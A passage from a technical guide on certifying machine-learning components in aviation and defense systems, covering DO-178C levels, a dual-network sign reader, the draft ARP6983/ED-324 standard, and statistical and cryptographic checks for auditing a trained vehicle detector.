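- The measure that the team calls precision divides correct detections by the number of signs present. False alarms don't lower it.
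- In the tests with poor visibility or no sign, the team accepted "no detection" as a correct answer every time. A network that never reported anything would have passed all of them.

Dmitriev and colleagues say that the real-world test was meant to demonstrate the concept and was not full-scale testing. Their analysis establishes that a trained network can meet the Level D objectives as written. It doesn't restore the check for unintended functions, but the standard tolerates that gap at Level D because a failure would do little harm.

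A military program should be careful about borrowing this reasoning, because DO-178C's levels are based on effects on flight safety. A vehicle detector that only advises an operator might qualify for Level D, but troops who rely on the video could still be badly harmed if the detector misses a truck. The program has to decide separately how much assurance the mission needs.

### Two dissimilar networks for the next level

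At Level C, tracing the low-level requirements becomes an objective. The Level C version of the sign reader can warn the pilot or brake the aircraft automatically, for example if it is about to cross a holding position without permission. Dmitriev and colleagues added a second network and a monitor that compares the two, instead of trying to trace the weights.

The team made the two networks as different as it could. The first, YOLOv2, is a fast detector with a 19-layer core, which the team built in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The second, Faster R-CNN, has a 50-layer core and proposes likely locations before classifying them. A different person built it in Python and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane. The monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks detect the same kind of sign and their boxes overlap by at least 0.32.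 Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The team argues that each network therefore needs to meet only Level D for the whole system to meet Level C.

The team analyzed 23 objectives that Level C adds. It met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network instead of the final code. It used the two-network architecture to justify the other five, which include the trace from low-level to high-level requirements and test coverage of the code. One of the five, on how parts of the program exchange data and control, may not need this justification because, according to the team's own analysis, conventional methods could satisfy it.

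Comparing two networks is a reasonable substitute for part of the missing check. If one network has learned an odd rule about tarpaulins, the other probably hasn't, and the monitor will detect the disagreement. But the monitor can't detect a mistake that both networks make. Both were developed from the same data requirements, which left out night, so both may fail to recognize a sign in the dark, and the monitor would then detect no disagreement.

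The 0.32 threshold also needs checking. The team chose it to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, using a curve fitted to the measured overlaps. They reported that the curve had a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. But overlaps lie between 0 and 1, and values in that range with a mean of 0.66 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.47. At least one of the figures must be wrong, so an auditor should recalculate the threshold from the raw measurements.

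It is unclear whether EASA would accept the lower level for each network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction just because a machine-learned component is part of a larger system. The argument for the sign reader's reduction is stronger because it relies on two different networks and a monitor, but a developer would be wise to get EASA's agreement before building the second network.

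The same design could cause the vehicle detector to fail the FCA. The monitor suppresses any answer on which the networks disagree, so the system flags a vehicle only when both networks find it. If each network finds 94% of vehicles and their misses are independent, the system flags only 88%, below the required 90%. The program could instead have the system flag a vehicle when either network finds it, which would raise the detection rate but also let through the false alarms of both. Two networks with a strict monitor suit functions where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, such as automatic braking.

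### The draft standard and EASA's learning assurance

A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for European aviation, has been writing a dedicated standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. According to the committee's presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and only up to Level C. It applies to both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A network that chose an aircraft's landing sites could well belong to Level A or B, which the first issue doesn't cover.

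The draft's main new concept is the ML constituent, which came from EASA. An ML constituent is a bounded set of one or more models, and the data processing they need to run, that engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, describes it as a level between the system and the individual hardware or software item.

For the vehicle detector, the constituent would include the program that resizes each video frame, the model, and the step that merges overlapping boxes, but not the camera or the operator's screen. This boundary matters for tracing because a change outside the model's weights can alter the results. If an engineer halves the width and height of the incoming frames, a car that was 44 pixels long becomes 22 pixels long, and the detector may miss it. Tracing a requirement to the constituent applies it to the resizing program as well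 as the model.

Developers then follow what the committee and EASA call a W-shaped process. The conventional process is drawn as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds a second V for machine learning, in which developers specify the data, train the model and verify it before it goes onto aircraft hardware. Conventional standards, including DO-178C, still govern the software and hardware that implement the constituent.

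EASA uses the term learning assurance for planned, systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The constituent must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and continue to work on new and slightly altered inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the objectives require developers to define and verify the quality of their data, test the model on independent data, and quantify how far its performance might fall on unfamiliar cases.

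This approach instead traces requirements to the records in the substitute chain. EASA's guidance has no counterpart to DO-178C's objective of tracing low-level to high-level requirements, according to the Level C analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) acknowledged that conventional requirements may not fully describe a learned model's behavior, and that it can't be separated from the data and the learning process.

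*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports critics' objection that some of EASA's objectives can be verified only by experiment and others cannot be verified at all. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds little guidance on how to maintain trace links between the system's operating conditions, those of the constituent, and the networks inside it. For the vehicle detector, those links would include the one from "wooded terrain on winter nights" to an image specification, where the developers had to rely on judgment to choose 4,000 images.

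The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the deployed model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them. One proposal would go further and trace only the model and its certification data. The FAA's position fits the trace table, where the test result is the only direct evidence of what the file does. But a program that kept only test results would have had trouble finding the misspelled tag.

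### Whether the standard has been published

EUROCAE had not published ED-324 by late October 2026. The committee's first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and brought in about 1,800 comments. A public consultation followed from August to mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In June 2026, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee's web page, *WG-114*, later gave a target of December 31, 2026, and June 30, 2027, for the supporting information and the worked use cases, but these dates may slip again.

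EASA's material is also unfinished. The agency published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024, and EASA (2026) took comments until August 12 on a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. A separate proposal from November 2025 would turn the approach into detailed specifications. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific areas of aviation.

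Developers can still seek approval case by case. Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on a method of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a Level D function. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company submitted as evidence the network's design and the conditions it would operate in, the training data and procedure, and test results against its requirements. A military program could ask its contractor for the same evidence now. If it also wants to use ARP6983/ED-324, the contract should identify the draft by number and date, because the committee may change the text before publication. The contract should also list the trace links it requires, because a contractor who promises only to follow a draft may not be obliged to record which dataset version each training run used.

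## Conducting a functional configuration audit of a trained model

All the trace links a contract requires end at test records. In an FCA of the vehicle detector, the auditors have to establish that those records describe the detector being offered and that the results meet the specification. Under NASA guidance on software audits, auditors should have no direct responsibility for the product, and they sample the records instead of reading every one. For the detector, they can check all 13 performance requirements (detection in each of the 12 operating conditions, plus false alarms) and sample from the thousands of trials used to test them.

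### Fix the configuration under audit

The auditors begin by listing everything that can change the detector's answers, including the weights file (identified by its hash), the program that resizes video frames, the step that merges overlapping boxes, the software libraries and the decision threshold. The threshold is the confidence score above which the detector reports a vehicle. It affects both detection and false alarms, but it is easy to overlook because it may be a single number in a settings file.

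| Threshold | Vehicles found | False alarms per 10 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | 4.0 |
| 0.45 | 91% | 1.8 |
| 0.60 | 84% | 0.7 |

If the contractor measured detection at a threshold of 0.30 and false alarms at 0.60, both reports show a pass, although none of the three thresholds meets both requirements. Auditors can spot this failure when the two reports give different thresholds or when one gives none.

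### Match each requirement to its test record

Under the Department of Defense handbook, the contractor should supply a matrix before an FCA that lists each requirement beside its test plan, procedure and results. A common failure is a row whose test measured something other than what the requirement specifies. For example, the requirement for wooded terrain on winter nights might count passes, while its row cites 200 successes and misses counted from individual video frames of only four passes. An auditor can spot this error by checking whether the number of trials is too large for the number of flights.

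Auditors should also start from the contractor's list of test runs and check that each one appears in the matrix. If the run numbers go from 41 to 44, they should ask for runs 42 and 43. The contractor may have stopped those runs because of a broken camera, or the detector may have failed them.

### Confirm which model produced each record

The handbook tells auditors to check that software test results "reflect correct software version", and NASA also uses audits to confirm that the build under test conforms to the approved baseline. A contractor can easily test one version of a trained model and deliver another without anyone noticing, because the training program saves many checkpoints (copies of the weights at different moments) and most of the later ones work.

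Ordinary development practice can cause the same error. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes cross-validation, in which developers split their data into, say, five parts, called "folds", and train five models, testing each on the part left out of its training. They then train a final model on all five parts. The five scores help developers choose settings, but none of them measures the delivered model's performance. Auditors should suspect this error if a report gives an average across folds, or if the test is older than the weights file.

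The most direct check is to rerun part of the test, which NASA's guidance also suggests. The auditors pick 50 recorded passes at random, run the delivered configuration on them and compare its confidence scores with those in the record. They need the scores because different checkpoints can produce nearly the same hits and misses. Two that each find 94% of vehicles must agree on at least 88% of them. If the record gives 0.873 for a truck and the rerun gives 0.872, different hardware may explain the gap. If the rerun gives 0.79, and most other passes show gaps of that size, a different model or different settings probably produced the record.

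### Check the test set for leaks

The Department of Defense expects its test organizations to insist on accreditation of any data reserved for independent testing, so auditors should ask who accredited the detector's test set. They also need to check for near-duplicates of training images in it, such as neighboring video frames. They can use a program to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspect the closest pairs by eye.

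Suppose 60 of the 200 passes in one condition closely match training images. The detector finds all 60 of those vehicles and 127 of the other 140. It appears to pass, because it missed 13 and the 200-trial plan allows 14 misses. But the gap between its 100% score on the familiar cases and its 90.7% score on the new ones reveals the leak. On 140 new cases, a detector that finds exactly 90% of vehicles would score at least that high nearly half the time.

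Developers can also tune the threshold on the test data. If the detector misses 17 vehicles at a threshold of 0.50, and three of those vehicles scored 0.47, 0.44 and 0.41, lowering the threshold to 0.40 leaves exactly 14 misses, and the detector meets the requirement. The new threshold may be a real improvement, but the auditor can no longer use these 200 passes to test it. Signs of such tuning include a settings file changed after the first test run, an oddly precise threshold such as 0.407, and several conditions in which the detector meets the requirement with exactly the permitted number of misses.

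### Find out how often anyone has used the test set

A test set can also lose its value through repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. Developers look at the score, change something and look again, so their choices come to fit the chance features of those images. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this effect on data that contained nothing to learn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. A simulated analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then added up 500 of them to predict the label. The classifier scored over 63% on the test set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

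A short calculation shows where the 63% comes from. With 10,000 cases, the correlation between a random measurement and the label typically differs from zero by about 0.01. The analyst kept only measurements whose correlations were at least that far from zero, so their average distance from zero was about 0.015. Adding 500 of them shifts the total toward the right answer by about 500 × 0.015 = 7.5. The total has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22, so the shift is about a third of a standard deviation, which puts 63% of cases on the right side.

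Later evidence from practice is more reassuring. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on newly collected images and found that the models kept nearly the same ranking, despite years of reuse of the original test set. In a follow-up, Roelofs and colleagues found that public leaderboard rankings on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, were a good guide to rankings on data the organizers had held back. That study covered about a hundred competitions, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which proposes a way to estimate overfitting to a reused test set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined the automated tuning of training settings and found that, in about 60% of runs, there was no harm from tuning too closely to the validation scores.

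These findings are less reassuring for an FCA than they seem, because an FCA compares a detector's score with a fixed limit, not with other detectors' scores. If three detectors find 95%, 93% and 91% of vehicles on an old test set and 89%, 87% and 85% on a new one, their ranking hasn't changed, but all three now fall below the limit. The vehicle detector's test set, with 200 cases in each condition, is also much smaller than a typical benchmark. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that machine learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 cases. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found severe overfitting on small samples, even with the Ladder, a leaderboard method designed to prevent it.

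The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if developers choose the model with the lowest test error, that error will understate the model's true error, "sometimes substantially". The understatement is much smaller on larger tests. Suppose a contractor has 20 detectors that each truly find 90% of vehicles, and submits the one with the best score. If the scores vary independently, its score will average about 94% on a test of 200 cases but only 90.6% on a test of 10,000.

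Auditors should therefore ask for a log of every time anyone scored a model on the test set. If no log exists, they should treat the set as used and ask for new test cases.

### Check labels and coverage

The Department of Defense guidebook lists mislabeled data among the problems for reviewers to find, but the list gives no acceptable error rate. For an FCA, label errors matter if they could reverse the result. On winter nights in wooded terrain, the detector missed 11 of 200 vehicles, and the plan allows 14 misses, so four wrong labels could turn that pass into a failure.

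Suppose two people relabel 100 passes chosen at random from all 2,400, without seeing the detector's answers, and find no errors. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the labels are wrong. At that rate, six of the 200 winter-night labels could be wrong, and the true figure may be higher because trucks are harder to see at night. The auditors should therefore have all 200 relabeled. If the detector had missed only eight vehicles, another six misses hidden by wrong labels would still have left it within the limit.

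Vehicles that nobody labeled are harder to find. If the labelers overlooked 10 trucks under trees and the detector missed eight of them, it actually found 191 of 210 trucks and missed 19, not 11. Labelers are more likely to overlook the same vehicles as the detector when developers use it to suggest labels, because a person checking the suggestions may not notice what it left out. Labels that match the detector's boxes to the pixel are a strong sign that they began as its suggestions.

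Contractors naturally dispute the labels on vehicles their detector missed, and some of their objections will be right. But a review limited to misses can only raise the score. If the auditors accept any corrections, they should have someone review every case in that condition to the same standard.

To assess coverage, the guidebook suggests checking that the test data are at least as diverse and complete as the training data. A test set can contain 200 winter-night passes that all come from one airfield on two nights. Auditors can find this by counting sites, dates and vehicle types as well as passes. They should also ask how many images are synthetic, since a simulated image of a snowfield may lack the glare and blur of a real one.

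### Recompute the results

The auditors then use their own program to recalculate every result from the detector's raw outputs and the checked labels. They should start with the exclusions. Suppose testers flew 209 passes and the contractor removed nine because of "sensor faults", leaving 14 misses in 200, or 93% found. If eight of the nine excluded passes were misses, the full record was 22 misses in 209, or 89.5% found. Real sensor faults would have removed more successes, unless they made the vehicles harder to detect. In that case, the requirement may cover those sensor states.

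Next, they calculate a separate score for each operating condition, because a strong average can hide poor performance in one of them. An auditor should be suspicious of a report that gives only an overall score or includes far fewer trials in the difficult conditions.

Auditors can also look for weak spots within a condition. Anderson-Cook (2019), in *How to Host a Data Competition*, recommends regression models for comparing contest entries across scenario types. For the detector, a logistic regression could estimate how vehicle color, altitude or snow depth changes the odds of a miss. However, if the auditors run independent tests on 20 factors that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one factor will seem to matter. Such a finding justifies more tests but does not by itself count as a failure.

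### Twelve conditions, one decision

If the detector must pass in all 12 conditions, a deficient one still has at most a 10% chance of being accepted, but the risk of rejecting a good one rises because it can fail in any of the 12.

| Chance of passing each condition | Chance of passing all 12 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

If a program manager accepted 11 passes out of 12 under the 200-trial plan, the chance of accepting a detector that finds 95% of vehicles in every condition would rise from 38% to 76%. However, there would also be a 41% chance of accepting a detector that finds 95% in 11 conditions and none on winter nights in wooded terrain. A better solution is a detector with more margin, since one that truly finds 97% of vehicles in every condition passes all 12 tests about 99% of the time.

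### Several candidates, one contract

The 10% limit applies to one candidate. If a contractor submits deficient detectors until one passes, and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that one passes within k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 19% for two attempts, 41% for five and 65% for ten. This assumes independent results, as when testers use new cases each time. Near-identical candidates scored on the same cases tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes is lower. But if the contractor studies detailed results between attempts, it can fit the next candidate to the test set, and the formula no longer applies.

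Dwork and colleagues proposed controlling this with a method called SparseValidate, which gives developers only yes-or-no answers about the withheld data. If every rejected candidate gets only the answer "fail", the contractor does not learn which images caused the failure. Each new candidate is then no more likely to pass falsely than if the contractor had designed it before the first test, and the chance that any candidate passes falsely is at most the sum of the individual chances.

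A program that allows three candidates could therefore lower the limit from 14 misses to 12. A detector that truly finds 90% of vehicles passes that test 3.2% of the time, so the chance that at least one of three such candidates passes is at most 9.6%. The lower limit also reduces a 95% detector's chance of passing in each condition from 92% to 80%, so such a detector passes in all 12 conditions only 7% of the time. A 97% detector still passes in all 12 about 91% of the time.

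This guarantee depends on the testers saying nothing more. If they reveal which of the 12 conditions a candidate failed, there are 4,095 possible answers instead of one. In the proof by Dwork and colleagues, the limit on the probability of a false pass grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, so it would quickly exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. The contractor needs to know what to fix, so the program office can provide a separate set of cases for diagnosis.

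Dwork and colleagues' other method, Thresholdout, compares each score with the training score and adds random noise before releasing any correction. It prevented overfitting in their experiment, but that experiment used 10,000 test cases and less cautious settings than their proof requires. The method is poorly suited to conditions with only 200 cases each.

### Examine the model inside the full system

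A model that passes tests on stored images can fail aboard the aircraft. AcqNotes' *Software Functional Configuration Audit*, a summary of Air Force guidance, says that if a software item can be fully verified only after integration, its final FCA should use the integration test results.

Timing is a common problem. Suppose the laboratory computer processed 30 frames a second but the computer on the aircraft processes only two. The detector must flag a vehicle within three seconds, so it would have six frames to work with instead of 90. Auditors can look for dropped frames in the flight computer's log. They can also have the testers replay all 2,400 recorded passes through that computer and compare the results with the laboratory's. A smaller number of live flights can then check what a replay can't, such as the effects of vibration and the camera itself.

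Auditors should check interfaces just as carefully. NASA's guidance cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999 after two teams' software used different units. The investigation board recommended an audit of all data passed between NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and its contractor to check that it met the specification. For the detector, auditors should check the order of the color channels, the range of pixel values and the coordinates of the boxes on the operator's screen. If the flight software swaps red and blue, the detector will still run without an error message, but it may miss more vehicles.

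### Record discrepancies and decide on them

Under the Department of Defense handbook, an auditor who finds a problem records the item, the requirement, a description of the discrepancy and a recommendation. A panel of government and contractor officials decides which of these reports to submit to the contractor, who typically has a few hours to agree, supply more information or dispute the finding. The panel then closes the matter or assigns an action with a deadline, and the two chairs sign the record.

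Suppose the detector passes in 11 conditions but misses 18 of 200 vehicles in wooded terrain on summer nights. The auditor should record that the detector did not demonstrate the requirement, not that it finds fewer than 90% of vehicles, since it found 91% in the test. A common failure at this stage is to exclude missed vehicles after the test, for example by deciding that four of the missed trucks were "too well hidden" to count. An auditor can detect this by comparing the date of the definition of which vehicles count with the date of the test.

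The contractor can retrain the detector and submit it as a new candidate, or ask for a deviation, which is permission to deliver specific units that don't meet a requirement. The handbook classes a departure in performance as major, so a government CCB must decide on it. If safety is involved, the deviation is critical, and the government should approve it only in the most extenuating circumstances. The government should also get something in return, such as a lower price. If the contractor keeps asking for the same deviation, the requirement may be too strict, and the government should ask for a Class I ECP to revise it.

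The CCB might approve a deviation for the detector on condition that operators don't rely on it in wooded terrain on summer nights. Operators would then know where the detector fell short, which they wouldn't under a general rule of 11 passes out of 12. But the deviation weakens the statistical protection that came from rejecting the detector after any failure. If a detector falls slightly short in three conditions, the chance that it wrongly passes at least one of those three tests can reach 27%. If that happens, a program that grants deviations only for the failures would accept the detector in a condition where it is deficient.

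### What the auditor can sign

In the handbook's sample FCA certificate, auditors assert that "the design meets the CI performance and system specification requirements" (a CI is a configuration item). They can assert this about the battery warning because they can read its design. For the detector, they should certify only the tested performance of a named configuration. The following draft continues the invented example.

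> The undersigned audited the vehicle detector consisting of model file 3.2 and the software and settings in Attachment A, including a decision threshold of 0.50. They reran 50 recorded passes on this configuration, and its outputs matched the test record. Government testers scored the detector on 200 vehicle passes in each of 12 operating conditions, using independent test set version 4. No one had scored a candidate on this set before. Attachment B lists the results, the label checks and all excluded passes. In 11 conditions, the detector missed no more than 14 vehicles. For each of these conditions taken separately, this shows with 90% confidence that it finds at least 90% of vehicles. It raised no false alarms in 24 representative flight hours, which shows with 90% confidence a rate of no more than one per 10 hours. In wooded terrain on summer nights, the detector missed 18 vehicles,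 too many to demonstrate the requirement, and Deviation 7 prohibits reliance on it in that condition. These findings apply only to the listed configuration, and to vehicles, places and sensor states that the test set represents. The undersigned did not establish how the detector recognizes vehicles, and cannot rule out faults or hidden behavior that the tests did not trigger.

The confidence figure depends on file 3.2 having been the first candidate. If it had been the third, and the contractor had learned only that the first two failed, the chance of a false pass in a given condition could be as high as 28%. The confidence stated on the certificate would then have to be 72% instead of 90%, unless the testers had set a stricter limit beforehand.

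A program manager may also ask the auditors to remove the final paragraph because it sounds like a disclaimer. They should keep it, because otherwise a unit preparing to fly the detector over a desert would have no warning that the test set contained no desert data.

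## Conducting a physical configuration audit by hash and signature

The FCA certificate for the vehicle detector covers only the files and settings in its attachment, so the PCA has to confirm that a delivered aircraft carries exactly those. Auditors can check that every delivered file is identical, bit for bit, to the recorded one. They can't check the detector's weights against a design the way they would measure a metal bracket and compare it with its drawing.

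Auditors need a manifest, which lists each file with its hash, and a digital signature over the manifest, which shows that the holder of a particular key approved it. They recalculate the hashes from the files on the aircraft and compare them with those in the manifest.

### Hashing the files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value. A toy version could add up a file's bytes and keep the last two digits of the total. If the bytes are 12, 40 and 71, the total is 123 and the hash is 23. Changing the 40 to 41 gives 24, which reveals the change. But swapping the 12 and the 40 still gives 23, so this function can miss accidental copying errors as well as deliberate forgeries.

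SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit anywhere in the file changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Without a shortcut, finding such a pair would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, and a machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 11 trillion years.

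This protection matters most when the supplier might be dishonest. Researchers can construct pairs of files that have the same hash under MD5, an older function, so a supplier could submit one file for testing and deliver the other. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the main open-source signing tool for models supports SHA-256 and BLAKE2. Of the two, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has approved only SHA-256, so a defense contract should specify it.

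### Signing the manifest

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a signature format for models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format lists every file in a bundle with its hash and adds one signature covering the whole list. The list and signature go into a separate file beside the model, so signing or checking the model doesn't require repackaging it.

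A single signature over the manifest is safer than a signature on each file. Suppose version 3.1 of the detector used a threshold of 0.30 and version 3.2 uses 0.50. With separate signatures, someone could combine the new weights with the old settings and every signature would still be valid. With a signed manifest, the old settings file would not match its entry.

To sign the manifest, the contractor's program hashes it and combines the result with a private key, which only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In a small example using RSA, a long-established method, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the manifest's hash is 4, the signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The auditor calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches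 the hash. If someone alters the manifest so that its hash becomes 5, the auditor's calculation still gives 4, so the check fails.

Anyone can work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which nobody has a practical way to factor. The OpenSSF tool's examples use elliptic curves, a different calculation that also separates a private key from a public one.

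### Keeping the key

Anyone who can use the private key can produce a valid signature, so the auditors must examine how the contractor protects the key. The instructions for the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describe several arrangements. The simplest stores the key in an ordinary file, which an intruder can copy without leaving a trace.

A hardware device is safer if it keeps the private key inside and does the signing itself. However, the tool lets an engineer write the device's PIN into the line of text that identifies the key. Auditors should read the contractor's release script to check for that line, because if it contains the PIN, anyone who can run the script while the device is connected can sign a model.

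Sigstore, the open-source project behind the tool, also offers signing without a long-term key. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and the service records the event in a public, append-only log. The signer can monitor this log for unexpected signatures. A military program that does not want a public record of its releases can run a private version of the service. In either version, protecting the account is as important as protecting a long-term key would be.

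The contractor could sign the detector as soon as training ends, and the government's testers could add their own signature after the FCA. The auditors should ask who could use each key and compare the key's record of use with the list of releases. If the record shows five signatures but the contractor released only four versions, someone has to explain the extra signature.

### Checking the delivered aircraft

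The auditors can then verify the unit in five steps:

1. Obtain the public key separately from the delivery. If the key arrives on the same drive as the model, someone who replaced the model could have replaced the key too.
2. Use the key to check the signature on the manifest.
3. Compare the manifest with the one in the approved baseline. The signature on version 3.1 remains valid after version 3.2 comes out, so it won't reveal that the contractor delivered the old version.
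4. Copy the files from the aircraft's own storage and hash them on the auditors' computer. Compromised software on the aircraft could report the expected hashes whatever files it was running.
5. Compare the two lists for changed, missing and extra files.

Red Hat engineers demonstrated the basic check on Granite 3.2, an IBM language model. They signed the model, deleted one configuration file and ran the verification again, which failed with a signature mismatch.

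A successful result can still be misleading, because the tool lets signers leave files out. An example in the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* library skips the README file, and IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for Granite skip two items used by version-control software. Those exclusions are harmless, but if the detector's settings file were skipped, anyone could change the threshold without breaking the signature. Auditors should therefore read the signed list of files instead of relying on the success message. They should also record which version of the tool they used. IBM instructs users to install version 1.0.1, but the command beneath that instruction installs 1.1.1, which is the kind of mismatch between documentation and product that a PCA is meant to find.

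When a unit doesn't match its documentation, the Department of Defense handbook gives two remedies: bring the unit back into conformance or correct the record. For the detector, a technician can reload the approved files and hash them again within minutes. A file of five million weights is about 20 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can hash it in under a second. The program can therefore check every aircraft instead of only a representative one. The handbook also makes whoever installs a later modification responsible for verifying and reporting it, so a squadron that loads new weights should report each aircraft's new manifest hash.

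### What the manifest has to list

The detector's answers depend on much more than its weights, and the audit covers only what the manifest lists.

| Item | What someone could change unnoticed if the manifest omits it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The rule by which the detector recognizes vehicles |
| Architecture | The arithmetic applied to the weights. Without its max steps, the two-unit network described earlier outputs 3.5 at x = 0.5 instead of 3 |
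| Preprocessing | The image that reaches the model, through a new scaler or color conversion |
| Class list | The meaning of each output. Swapping "truck" and "cow" makes the detector flag cattle and ignore trucks |
| Decision thresholds | The balance between missed vehicles and false alarms |
| Runtime libraries | How the computer carries out the arithmetic or merges overlapping boxes |
| Prompts, for a language model | Its standing instructions, such as an order to report uncertain sightings |
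| Tool settings, for a language model | Which databases it can search and which programs it can run |

To test whether the manifest is complete, the auditors can install only the listed files on a clean computer and rerun the 50 recorded passes they used at the FCA. If the detector doesn't start, a file is missing from the list. If it starts but gives clearly different scores, something else on the original computer was affecting the results. This may have been an unlisted file or a setting, such as a new threshold that a technician typed into the command that starts the program. The contractor should put that command in a script and list the script too.

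When a vendor runs a language model on its own servers, the government can hash the prompts and tool settings it controls but not the model's weights. It has to rely on the vendor's word that the model hasn't changed.

### Four combinations of hash and behavior

Programs often record only the hash of the weights file. The table shows how that hash can agree or disagree with the detector's behavior.

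| | Same behavior | Different behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Same hash** | Two aircraft carry identical files and settings | Someone changed a threshold or image scaler outside the manifest |
| **Different hash** | One trivial bit changed | One important bit changed, or the contractor retrained the model |

When two aircraft have the same hash and the same behavior, they produce the same scores on the 50 replayed passes, apart from small rounding differences if their processors differ. The auditors want this result, which requires both the weights and the other items in the table of manifest contents to match.

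The hash can also stay the same while the behavior changes. On winter nights in wooded terrain, the detector found 189 of 200 vehicles at a threshold of 0.50. Suppose nine of those vehicles scored between 0.50 and 0.60. If a technician raises the threshold to 0.60, the detector finds 180 and misses 20, but the test plan allows at most 14 misses. The weights file hasn't changed, so its hash still matches.

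Changing the image scaler can have a similar effect. One scaler might average neighboring pixels, so that brightness values of 200 and 100 become 150, while another keeps the first pixel and drops the second, leaving 200. Across a whole image, that difference could hide the faint outline of a truck. If the settings file and the scaler are in the manifest, the auditors will find a change to either.

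A model file's hash can change even when the model's behavior does not. Each weight typically takes up 32 bits. If the last bit of a weight of 0.31 flips, the weight changes by about 0.00000003, and the detector would almost certainly find and miss the same vehicles. Saving the file again with a new date in its header or reordering the units in a layer also changes the hash.

The auditors should still record the discrepancy. Something altered a controlled file, and it could have been a failing disk or an intruder. Reloading the approved file is easier than proving that the altered one is harmless.

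One flipped bit can also change the behavior completely. If the second of the 32 bits flips instead of the last, the weight of 0.31 becomes about 10³⁸, and the detector's scores are likely to become meaningless. An auditor can't tell from the hashes which flip was harmless, because the size of the difference between two hashes is unrelated to the size of the change in the files. Retraining normally changes both the hash and the behavior. Compressing or compiling the model for the flight computer changes the hash and may change the behavior.

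A matching hash therefore proves, for practical purposes, that the delivered file has the same bits as the file used to calculate the recorded hash. It doesn't establish that the model works, who made it or what else affects its output. It does mean that the FCA results for model file 3.2 apply to every copy of that file, provided the rest of the configuration also matches. A different hash proves only that at least one bit differs.

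### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone used a particular key, but that person may not be its authorized holder. Suppose an intruder copies the contractor's key on March 3 and the contractor discovers the theft on May 20. The intruder's signatures from those 11 weeks look exactly like the contractor's. If the contractor recorded its own signatures in a protected log, it can identify them and reject the rest. Without the log, the program has to treat every signature from that period as suspect.

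A valid signature shows only that the model hasn't changed since it was signed, although Sigstore's instructions claim that a signature from a trusted identity shows that nobody has tampered with the model "after training". If the contractor moves the weights between two servers and signs them a week later, an intruder could change them during that week and the signature would still verify. The training program should record the hash of the weights as the run ends, so that auditors can compare it with the manifest.

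The signature also doesn't show that the model was sound. Risks in a model's supply chain include altered weights, hidden behavior built into the architecture, and malicious code that runs when a program loads the model file (Google, 2025). A signature exposes such changes if someone makes them after signing. If the supplier planted a backdoor before signing, or if the model has no backdoor but can't detect trucks at night, the signature confirms only that the model arrived unchanged.

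Signatures also don't complete the trace from training data to behavior. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that OpenSSF signing does not cover the provenance of training data. Maruseac and colleagues say that a manifest can include datasets, but this would show only which data files the contractor signed, not that the training run used them.

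The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats a signature as a claim by its signer and leaves the customer to decide which claims to trust. A program office should record that decision before delivery. For the detector, the office might accept only version 3.2, and only if both the contractor and the government testers have signed it.

### Bills of materials for AI

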